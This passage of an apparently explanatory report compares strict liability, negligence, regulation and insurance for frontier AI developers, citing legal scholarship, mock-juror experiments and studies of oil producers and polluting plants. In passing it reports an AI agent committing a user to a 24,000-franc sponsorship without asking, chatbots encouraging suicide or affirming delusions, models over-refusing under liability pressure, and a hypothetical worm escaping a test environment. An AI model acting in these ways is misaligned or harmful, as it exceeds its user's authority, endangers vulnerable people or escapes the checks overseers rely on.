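It is less clear whether courts could make this change without new legislation. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law, treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk despite reasonable care and is not in common usage. Weil considers the second condition clearly met because training a frontier model takes so much computing power. The dispute would then be about how much risk remains after reasonable care.

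### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Weil's argument about prices assumes that developers can charge for most of the good their models do. Ramakrishnan disputes this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that a technology with as many uses as the internet will probably produce large benefits for people who never pay the developer. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit.

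Suppose the deployment that brought in 3.8 and cost society 4.2 also gives other people benefits worth 2 that the developer cannot charge for. It is then worth 5.8 and ought to go ahead, but strict liability would still stop it, while negligence would not. Any uncollected benefit above 0.4 reverses the earlier conclusion. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market, or cut their production, in this way.

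Shavell and Weil both argue that governments should keep strict liability for harm and subsidise activities whose benefits the provider cannot collect. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a model answers a particular question. Suppose a user asks for the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse far too often, and a grant to the company would not reduce its liability for that answer. The subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, which would take a great deal of expertise to administer. This objection is persuasive for everyday questions, where nearly all users are harmless and many people each benefit a little from an answer. It is less persuasive for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, because the possible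 harm is much larger.

Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability would make developers pay for misuse they could do little about. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. A university might adapt a model to diagnose rare diseases, do it badly and harm a patient. A general rule of strict liability would make the original developer liable in both cases. Weil's proposal is narrower. It covers only foreseeable harm that arises from what makes the activity dangerous, so the developer of the model that taught programming might well not be liable.

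But a narrower rule requires deciding which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid unaided probably qualifies. Models that find flaws in software, whether complicated or simple, are harder to classify. Ramakrishnan argues that the only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh risks against benefits, which negligence does openly. He also points out that courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users. That obstacle would be smaller for internal research, where the developer is the user.

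Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, judges each type of AI separately by asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He rejects enterprise liability, a form of strict liability, for AI financial advisers. The risk that remains after good advice is a market fall, which would hurt all the customers at once and which the company could neither prevent nor insure against.

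### Can releasing a model be careless in itself?

In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that science cannot yet predict or prevent. In those cases, a negligence claim would fail because a court could not name a reasonable precaution that the developer had left out.

Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model can itself be the careless act. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Courts excuse unnecessary car journeys because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but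 it has not accepted the release of models that may behave dangerously for reasons nobody understands. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

These precedents work best against a release that nobody should have made. They do much less about the deployment that brought in 3.8, since a jury is unlikely to fault a careful company for one deployment too many, or a developer for running a slightly risky experiment 10,000 times when 2,000 would have been enough. Shavell's point about activity levels therefore still holds for decisions about how much to do, although Ramakrishnan has a good answer to Weil about the most reckless releases.

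### Proving that the developer was careless

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, which usually requires finding out what happened inside the company. A negligence claim also requires proof that the carelessness caused the injury. Weil considers this a serious obstacle, because someone who proves that a developer skipped a safety test must still show that the test would have prevented the injury.

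Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax such requirements when there is strong evidence of carelessness. One of his examples is *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 ruling by Guido Calabresi, a federal judge who had earlier developed the theory of the cheapest cost avoider. Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

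Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" to make carelessness easier to prove. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, or assures a psychotic user that his mother is plotting to kill him, the behaviour alone would be enough to put the case before a jury. The injured person would not need an expert witness or internal documents, though the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. Courts already reason this way about some accidents, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

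He suggests two ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or whether it violated users' or third parties' clear expectations of safety. The doctrine would be especially useful because expert witnesses may be hard to find. Many independent specialists used to work for frontier developers, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to models.

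Counting every lapse by a safeguard as a malfunction could penalise developers for offering safeguards, since they could reduce their liability by promising fewer. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this a "perfection tax". He would ask whether the safeguard was more dangerous than consumers expected, given adequate warnings, so harm alone would not prove a malfunction. That standard suits customers better than third parties, because third parties never see the warnings.

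Ramakrishnan is open to applying product liability, which is strict for some kinds of defect, to the most flagrant malfunctions. But product liability generally covers only things that a company sells or distributes. It would miss harm from a model that only its developer was using, or that a thief had copied, whereas negligence covers both.

Better records would help under either rule. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an AI agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A log of the exchange can show whether the agent asked him about the sponsorship, and Yao would make keeping such logs part of a developer's duty of care. Poor records can weaken incentives on both sides. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* considers an AI that acts as a doctor. The records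 may not separate the AI's errors from a patient's failure to follow the treatment, and in that case making the AI's provider pay also insures patients against their own carelessness.

### How jurors divide the blame

Even with good evidence, jurors may not blame the company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 199 American mock jurors. Each read two of four short stories, in which generative AI contributed to a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript or a loss of data. They first divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. After being told that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

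About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one story. When they could no longer blame it, they often shifted its share to people other than the deployer. Three participants initially divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way, and one of them ended with the division in the last row of this table.

| Division of fault (%) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
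| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the deployer took over the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If all three shares rose in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| One participant's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share went to the victim, the user or both. This comparison is demanding because it counts any answer in which the deployer did not take on the AI's entire share. Compared with a proportional increase for the deployer, user and victim, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

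A shift of this size could change how careful a company is. In the worked example, suppose the developer is also the deployer, can pay in full, and owes damages only in proportion to its fault. If jurors would assign a careless developer 55% of the blame, basic care has an expected cost of 4.0 and full care costs 3.2, so the developer takes full care. If they would assign it only 30%, basic care costs 3.0, so the developer takes only basic care.

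The second half of the study looked at legal rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on compensation. In some American states, for example, a victim who is 50% at fault receives nothing. Few participants adjusted their findings so that the victim would be paid, though critics might expect jurors who know the rule to do so. After participants learned about such a rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. The combined effect was a shift of 3.9 percentage points in victims' favour (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), and none of the four rules had a clear effect by itself. One participant reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which allowed the victim to receive compensation, while giving the same reasons as before.

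Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely adopt joint and several liability, which lets victims collect all the damages due to them from any careless deployer or user. This rule would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim. The participants answered alone after reading about a paragraph, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and argue with each other. Blame may therefore shift more or less in court than it did in the study.

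### Harm that no developer could pay for

Ramakrishnan argues that, for the largest harms, the judgment-proof problem favors negligence. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, or release it in a more profitable way with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer all its assets, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, but not strict liability, a company's lawyers could tell its managers that good safety practice offers some protection against ruin.

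His more detailed example shows how limited this protection is. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible catastrophe that would cause $200 billion in damage. It can spend $10 million, $50 million or $200 million on safety. The table shows its expected costs in millions of dollars, assuming courts never make mistakes.

| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Society's expected cost | Developer, strict liability | Developer, negligence, $50 million required | Developer, negligence, $200 million required |
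|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, a developer with $5 billion would spend $10 million on care and accept a 1% chance of losing everything, at a total expected cost of $60 million. Under negligence, it would spend $50 million if courts required that much, because meeting the standard would cost less than $60 million. Society would be best off if the developer spent $200 million, but the threat of damages could not make it do so. If courts required $200 million, it would still spend $10 million, as it would under strict liability. A developer would need more than $30 billion to lose before it chose to spend $200 million under negligence, and more than $37.5 billion under strict liability.

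Weil also accepts that ordinary damages fail once a company is bankrupt, and proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Ramakrishnan concludes that neither strict liability nor negligence can deal adequately with harms of this size. He also warns that a developer already facing a ruinous judgment might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to pay it, since it would have little left to lose.

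An economic model by Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, supports part of each position. It covers products such as self-driving cars, where either the user or the AI can cause an accident that harms third parties. The AI may also create an extreme risk, too large for anyone to pay for in full. Chen and Hua find that making the company pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can benefit society because it discourages the company from giving the AI too much autonomy, even if it also reduces research and development.

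Suppose, with invented numbers, that more autonomy adds 3 to the expected harm from ordinary crashes and 2 to the expected harm from a disaster, and that the company could pay almost nothing towards the disaster. If it pays only for the actual harm from crashes, it takes account of only 3 of the 5 in added harm. Charging it five-thirds of the harm from each crash would raise its expected payments for the added autonomy to 5. But research that makes only the disaster less likely would not reduce these payments, so the company would still have too little reason to do it. In the version of the model published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that liability cannot produce the best outcome when research is aimed at the extreme risk, and that regulation limiting that risk can do better.

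### Why liability can discourage developers from looking for danger

These calculations all assume that the developer knows how likely its model is to fail. Ramakrishnan's most serious worry is that liability gives developers a reason not to find out. Careful testing can help a company show that it took reasonable care. But the results can also help an injured person prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive to avoid testing. Regulators can order many of them to test their products, but frontier developers face much weaker requirements.

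Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Proof that the company was careless would matter less, but the company would have more to lose from proof that its model caused the harm, because that alone could make it liable. This could give a developer a reason to release a model in a way that makes harm harder to trace. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer's logs may show who used it in a cyberattack, but if the developer publishes the weights, victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a court could at least treat the riskier release as evidence that the developer was careless.

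Lawsuits can also uncover information. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Negligence law encourages injured people to look for this kind of evidence, because they usually have to show what the company did wrong. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would reduce that need, but he expects lawyers to keep looking for evidence of bad conduct because it can increase the damages.

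He suggests legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that harm someone after failing to investigate the risk or to hire independent evaluators. He doubts this would be enough, and wants outsiders to have the legal power to check that developers are looking for dangers properly.

The problem is much smaller when a developer bears a loss directly. A developer can test whether its model might delete its own research data without worrying that someone will use the results to sue. If the same model might delete a stranger's data, liability can make that loss just as expensive for the developer, but the stranger could also use the test results as evidence in a lawsuit.

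## When must someone check before harm occurs?

Courts act after somebody is hurt, while an inspector can act beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) is the usual economic guide to choosing between them. Shavell compares lawsuits with safety rules on four points: whether the people creating a risk know more about it than officials do, whether they could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought existing law broadly reflects these differences, since lawsuits control most ordinary accidents and officials directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

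When a developer's failures harm only itself, only the first of these points might be a problem. The developer cannot escape its own loss in court, and nobody has to hire a lawyer to make it bear that loss. An inspector would help only if officials understood something about the model that the developer did not.

### Shavell's four tests applied to frontier AI

Differences in what developers and regulators know mostly favour relying on lawsuits after harm rather than checks before it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect frontier developers to have much more information and technical skill than their regulators. A court can also judge each accident on its facts, whereas a regulator has to write a rule before knowing what will go wrong. But officials sometimes know more than developers. An agency that received incident reports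 from every developer might notice a pattern that no single developer could see, and a government can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons.

Lawsuits are better suited to everyday harm, which developers can usually pay for, and prior checks to catastrophes, which they may be unable to pay for. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares the size of a possible AI disaster to Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Even a developer that could pay might not have to. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair or bad for society.

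The chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Election interference may cause no injury that a court can compensate. Lawsuits are much better suited to harm that people can see, such as a model visibly shutting down a hospital's computers. Cases can take years or even decades, and most viable claims settle, so judges get few chances to clarify the law.

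Either lawsuits or inspections can be cheaper to run. Lawsuits cost nothing until there is harm, but older American estimates put their administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Inspections cost money even when nothing goes wrong, although there are only a few frontier developers to inspect. In the first worked example, making the developer take full care instead of basic care saved society $1.6 million, so a $2 million inspection would have been a waste even if it worked perfectly. The same inspection would be well worth its cost if a failure could cost outsiders $10 billion.

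Van der Merwe and colleagues want both regulation and lawsuits for frontier AI, but would prefer regulation if they had to choose. Companies may find it easier to win over one agency than the courts of 50 states. Courts also treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that breaks one risks paying damages as well as a fine.

### How a safety standard and lawsuits can work together

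In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) explains why combining liability with regulation is often better than using either alone. In his model, each firm knows how much harm it could do. The regulator knows only how these amounts vary across firms, so it has to set one standard for all. The threat of lawsuits encourages more dangerous firms to take more care, but still too little if victims might not sue or firms could not pay.

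Suppose three developers could cause $10 million, $30 million and $180 million of harm to outsiders, respectively, and would have no losses of their own. As in the first worked example, basic care costs $1 million and cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 4%, while full care costs $3 million and cuts it to 1%. Victims have a 50% chance of making the developer pay. The table's totals, in millions of dollars, include the cost of care and the expected harm.

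| Rule | Developer that could do 10 of harm | Developer that could do 30 | Developer that could do 180 | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits alone | No care | No care | Full care | 8.8 |
| Best single standard alone | Full care | Full care | Full care | 11.2 |
| Basic care required, plus lawsuits | Basic care | Basic care | Full care | 8.4 |
| Ideal | No care | Basic care | Full care | 8.0 |

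With lawsuits alone, the second developer expects to pay for only half the harm it causes, so it skips basic care. With regulation alone, the regulator would require full care from everyone because full care prevents so much harm at the third developer, but the other two would then spend more than their risks justified. With both, the regulator can require only basic care and rely on the threat of lawsuits to get the third developer to do more.

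This result depends on developers having enough to lose. If each had only $20 million, the threat of lawsuits would not lead any of them to take care. The regulator would have to require full care from all three again, and adding liability would make no difference. Frontier developers are probably close to this position for the worst catastrophes, though not for accidents whose damages they can pay.

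Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something firms do not about the danger. A standard can then correct firms' overconfidence, which would remain a problem even if they were rich and certain to be sued.

### Why approval alone is not enough

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) applies similar reasoning to the release of new algorithms. In the model, a developer chooses how different its algorithm will be from existing ones. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its side effects are harder to predict. The developer can release it to everyone immediately or first test it on a small group to learn how harmful it is. The developer suffers from the harm like any other member of the public, but ignores the harm to everyone else.

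A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the main results. A developer can build a cautious model that would earn $10 billion or an ambitious one that would earn $11 billion, and users would benefit by the same amount as the developer earns. Either model has a 10% chance of being disastrous and causing $200 billion of harm. Otherwise, the cautious model would cause $2 billion of harm and the ambitious one $6 billion. A quick, cheap test would show whether the model was disastrous. The developer would bear only a tiny share of any harm.

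| Rule | Model the developer builds | If the model is disastrous | Society's expected gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ambitious | Developer releases it | −14.4 |
| Regulator tests and approves | Ambitious | Regulator blocks it | 4.5 |
| Developer pays for all harm | Cautious | Developer tests and drops it | 7.2 |
| Developer pays, up to its earnings | Cautious | Developer releases it untested | −11.8 |
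| Developer pays, up to its earnings, and must test | Cautious | Developer tests and drops it | 7.2 |

Approval prevents the disaster, but the developer still builds the wrong model. Either model would pass if it were not disastrous, since each would do more good than harm. The developer ignores the additional $4 billion of harm from the ambitious model and chooses it because it earns $1 billion more. Full liability corrects this because the developer then counts all the costs and benefits that society would.

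Limited liability removes the developer's reason to test. A developer that releases a disastrous model loses all its earnings but nothing more, and it would also earn nothing if it tested the model and dropped it. The test is worth $19 billion to society but nothing to the developer, so the developer skips it to save even a small cost. In the full model, limited liability can also lead the developer to choose the wrong degree of novelty.

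Guerreiro and colleagues would therefore make testing compulsory and keep developers liable. If a test shows that a model would be disastrous, the developer knows that damages would take everything it earned from the release. Because it would also suffer a small share of the harm itself, it would drop the model without a regulator having to block it. Compulsory testing alone would not work, because a developer that owed no damages would release the disastrous model anyway. Testing does delay models that are safe enough to release immediately, but Guerreiro and colleagues consider this a small drawback because a test usually takes up only a small part of the time an algorithm is in use.

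Their remedy depends on a test that reveals the harm perfectly and hurts almost nobody. Real tests can miss dangers, and a frontier model may be dangerous during the test itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who test a model's abilities by asking it to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Someone would have had to check the containment before the test began, because a check required only before release would have come too late.

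### Compulsory insurance

Another approach is to make developers pay for possible catastrophes in advance, through insurance premiums. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. An accurate premium for full cover would be $2 billion if the chance of catastrophe was 1%, and $200 million if it was 0.1%. Spending another $190 million on safety to reduce the chance from 1% to 0.1% would save the developer $1.8 billion in premiums. An accurate premium could make this developer spend that money, which the threat of damages could not do.

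If insurance is compulsory, the insurer has to be able to tell how careful each developer is. If it charges careful and careless developers the same premium, they can't lower their premiums by taking more care, and full cover removes their fear of losing their own assets. Compulsory insurance could then make an accident more likely.

Developers may also be unable to buy enough insurance. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Zeballos-Roig reports a further warning that no single insurer may have the capacity (*Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). A law requiring $200 billion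 of insurance could therefore amount to a ban on frontier development, unless the government agreed to pay for losses above some limit.

### Insurers are starting to exclude AI

Businesses that use AI face a related problem with ordinary insurance. For years their general policies did not mention AI, so insurers often paid for AI-related losses without having charged for the risk. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording for most American general liability insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

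Insurers worry that one mistake can produce many claims at once. In an example from Lyons, a badly adjusted AI vision system passes an entire run of defective products before anyone notices. Insurers also have little data on past losses from which to calculate a premium. They had similar worries about hacking 20 years ago. They excluded it from general policies, then developed a large market in separate cyber insurance. AI exclusions could therefore be a step towards policies that price AI risk properly.

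By July 2026, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the new exclusions, according to a lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). She did not expect to learn how widely insurers would use them until customers renewed their policies, at the earliest. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. But in September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Some British insurers have begun to state that they cover it, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

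These exclusions have mixed effects on safety. A business without cover has to pay claims itself, which gives it more reason to be careful if it has money to lose. If it has little, its victims may get nothing. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries more that useful AI will spread too slowly, and proposes government measures to strengthen the insurance market.

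### When insurers can act as regulators

Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can sometimes do part of a regulator's job. They can inspect customers, charge them more for taking risks, refuse to cover them, make them pay the first part of any loss, and fund safety research. Whether this outweighs the carelessness that insurance encourages depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market.

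Trout thinks insurance has the most potential to reduce harm when catastrophes strike people who didn't buy the product. Customers do little to discourage such accidents, and managers are especially likely to underestimate the risk of them. But insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business from one another, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. A broad requirement to buy insurance of any kind might reward these practices.

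He therefore proposes an insurance requirement limited to catastrophic risks, designed so that the main developers form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He would bar developers from using a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the risk would stay with that company. Strict liability would also help, because the insurer could better estimate what it might have to pay.

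A single mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, would have no rival to undercut, and developers that had to pay for each other's disasters would want it to be strict. But a mutual with $50 billion would itself be unable to pay for all the damage in a $200 billion catastrophe. It would also be supposed to discipline its own owners, who might all prefer looser rules if these let them release models sooner.

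### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the developer responsible for the harm could not. He bases this on American guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the obligations of a member that becomes insolvent. Developers could set up a mutual to share these costs, and they could also agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour.

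In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer's rivals would owe $195 billion after the catastrophe. The extra $190 million of safety spending would cut their expected bill by about $1.8 billion, so they could pay for it and still be better off. A few companies that understand the technology would do the bargaining, whereas the Coasean bargain in the first section failed because 100,000 strangers could not organise themselves.

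A developer might become less careful if its rivals had to pay for its failures. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so that the developer would lose as much as it does now. He is not sure this is always best, because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology might go to a less careful company. If rivals paid earlier, they could treat the money as a loan to the developer.

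A more serious problem is how to divide the cost among developers. Friedman wants safer developers to pay less, but he suggests estimating their riskiness from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how large a developer is. A developer that grew quickly would owe more even if it was careful, and it would owe no less for greatly improving its security. Better measures would require somebody to inspect each developer. The scheme also depends on a court finding the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges, so it does not help when victims cannot trace the harm.

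### Charging more for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller accidents to charge developers for catastrophes they could never pay for. Suppose the same flaw gives a model a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. A developer with $5 billion would leave $195 billion of the catastrophe unpaid, an expected cost to outsiders of $195 million. If a court added $1.95 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, which the developer could afford, the developer would expect to pay that $195 million itself.

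The court would have to estimate the probability of an event that had never happened, and a tenfold error would make the punishment ten times too large or too small. Punitive damages of $1.95 billion would also be 195 times the harm in the case. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, so damages on this scale might not be upheld on appeal.

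These payments, like the extra damages for ordinary crashes in Chen and Hua's model, would not reward precautions that prevented only the catastrophe. If no smaller accident came before the catastrophe, courts would have no earlier case in which to award the damages.

### Ball's private oversight bodies

These proposals try to make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes protecting developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models if they voluntarily get certified first. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify that developers met a high standard of care.

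Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. Several private bodies could instead try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and developers could choose among them. These bodies might check whether a developer guards its models against jailbreaks, looks for illegal uses and tests the models properly.

Economic theory gives some support for checking before harm occurs. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that when courts make mistakes, the fear of unpredictable lawsuits can discourage useful innovation. If an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the firm, it may be worth setting safety standards in advance and reducing the penalties for firms that meet them. In some situations, meeting the standard should protect a firm from liability completely.

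In the three-developer example, if lawsuits stopped and the private bodies required only basic care, the developer that could cause $180 million of harm would drop from full to basic care, and the total expected cost would rise from 8.4 to 11.8. If the bodies could tell the developers apart and require the right level of care from each, the cost would fall to the ideal 8.0. The case for Ball's exchange therefore depends on private bodies knowing much more about each developer than a regulator with a single standard would.

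The certifying bodies would also have to be willing to use that knowledge. A body that demands expensive precautions may lose customers to a more lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and government would oversee the bodies, but officials would need enough expertise to recognise when a body is too lenient. Van der Merwe and colleagues think legislatures should be careful about letting compliance with a rule protect a developer from lawsuits.

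Ball proposes overseeing whole companies instead of individual models, which can change almost every week. This oversight could cover models that a developer uses only internally. But developers who join would get legal protection for when customers misuse a model, and an internal model has no customers. A developer worried mainly about accidents in its own research would therefore gain little protection by joining.

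## Do firms take more risk when others bear the loss?

Economists can rarely watch a company decide how careful to be, so they look for a change in the law that moved a loss from one party to another, and compare the companies it affected with similar ones it did not. The best such studies concern oil wells, chemical plants and car crashes. Most find that people and companies take less care when somebody else bears the loss, but the size of the effect varies from a few per cent to more than half, and some groups do not respond.

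### Oil producers in Texas

Abandoned oil wells can pollute groundwater if nobody plugs them. Before 2002, many small Texas producers could go bankrupt and leave the state to deal with their wells. Texas then required every producer to post a bond. Firms with little money usually did this by paying an insurer to cover environmental damage they left behind, up to a fixed amount. Insurers charge more to producers with weak finances or poor safety records, so risky producers had to pay for risks they had been passing to the public.

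In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to measure the effects of requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds. Each producer had to post its bond when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. Producers could not choose their renewal month, so Boomhower could compare those that already had bonds with similar ones that did not need them yet. Among the smallest 80% of firms, posting a bond reduced oil and gas output by about 5% on average.

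Other small producers closed. The table shows the share of each size group that left the industry in the year before the rule and in the year it took effect, according to Boomhower's online appendix.

| Size of producer | Left in the year before (%) | Left in the year of the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 |
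| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 |

After the rule, the number of unplugged wells that departing producers abandoned fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas bursts out of a well, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell noticeably among small producers but did not change among large ones.

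The pollution results are less certain than the results for closures and output, because they rest mainly on comparing Texas before and after the rule. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%, which is still large. Some producers may also have closed for reasons unrelated to their own risk. In 2003, supporters of a bill to relax the requirement argued that many small producers could not get reasonably priced bonds in the insurance market after September 11, 2001, according to an analysis by the Texas House Research Organization. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier version of the study, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015), found that the producers that left were more likely to have poor environmental records.

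Part of the improvement therefore came from a change in who was drilling. The bond requirement removed some of the worst producers, and larger firms with better records took over most of their output. A similar requirement would work differently in an industry with only a few companies, where losing any one of them would be a major event.

Oil and gas producers can also avoid the cost of plugging an old well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American wells with little revenue left often pass to lower-revenue firms. The wells keep producing about as much as comparable wells, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 a well, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so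 an old well can cost more to plug than it will earn in the rest of its life.

### Factories whose parent companies gained protection

A rich company can limit its losses in a similar way by owning a risky plant through a subsidiary, a separate company that can go bankrupt without bankrupting its parent. Under the US Superfund law, the government can make polluters clean up toxic sites. Cleanup costs an average of $43 million for each site on the government's priority list. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may try to collect from the parent. Some federal appeals courts used to allow this whenever the parent had the power to control the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

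The ruling changed little in regions whose courts already took this narrow view. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) therefore compares plants in those regions with plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection. It compares plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so that a company-wide policy change or a new use for one chemical would not distort the result. Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others.

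The plants did not produce more goods or employ more people, but they made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, where a parent has most to gain from protection, and in companies whose executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. Managers' own incentives therefore seem to have mattered as well as shareholders'. Share prices of the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time the Supreme Court heard the case, so investors apparently valued the protection.

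The study's main weakness is its emissions data, which plants report themselves and in pounds, a poor measure of how many people the waste harmed. Emissions in different regions might also have diverged for some other reason. The increase of 5–9% is modest, either because most plants were never likely to face a bill their subsidiary could not pay, or because something else, such as pollution permits, kept most of the waste under control.

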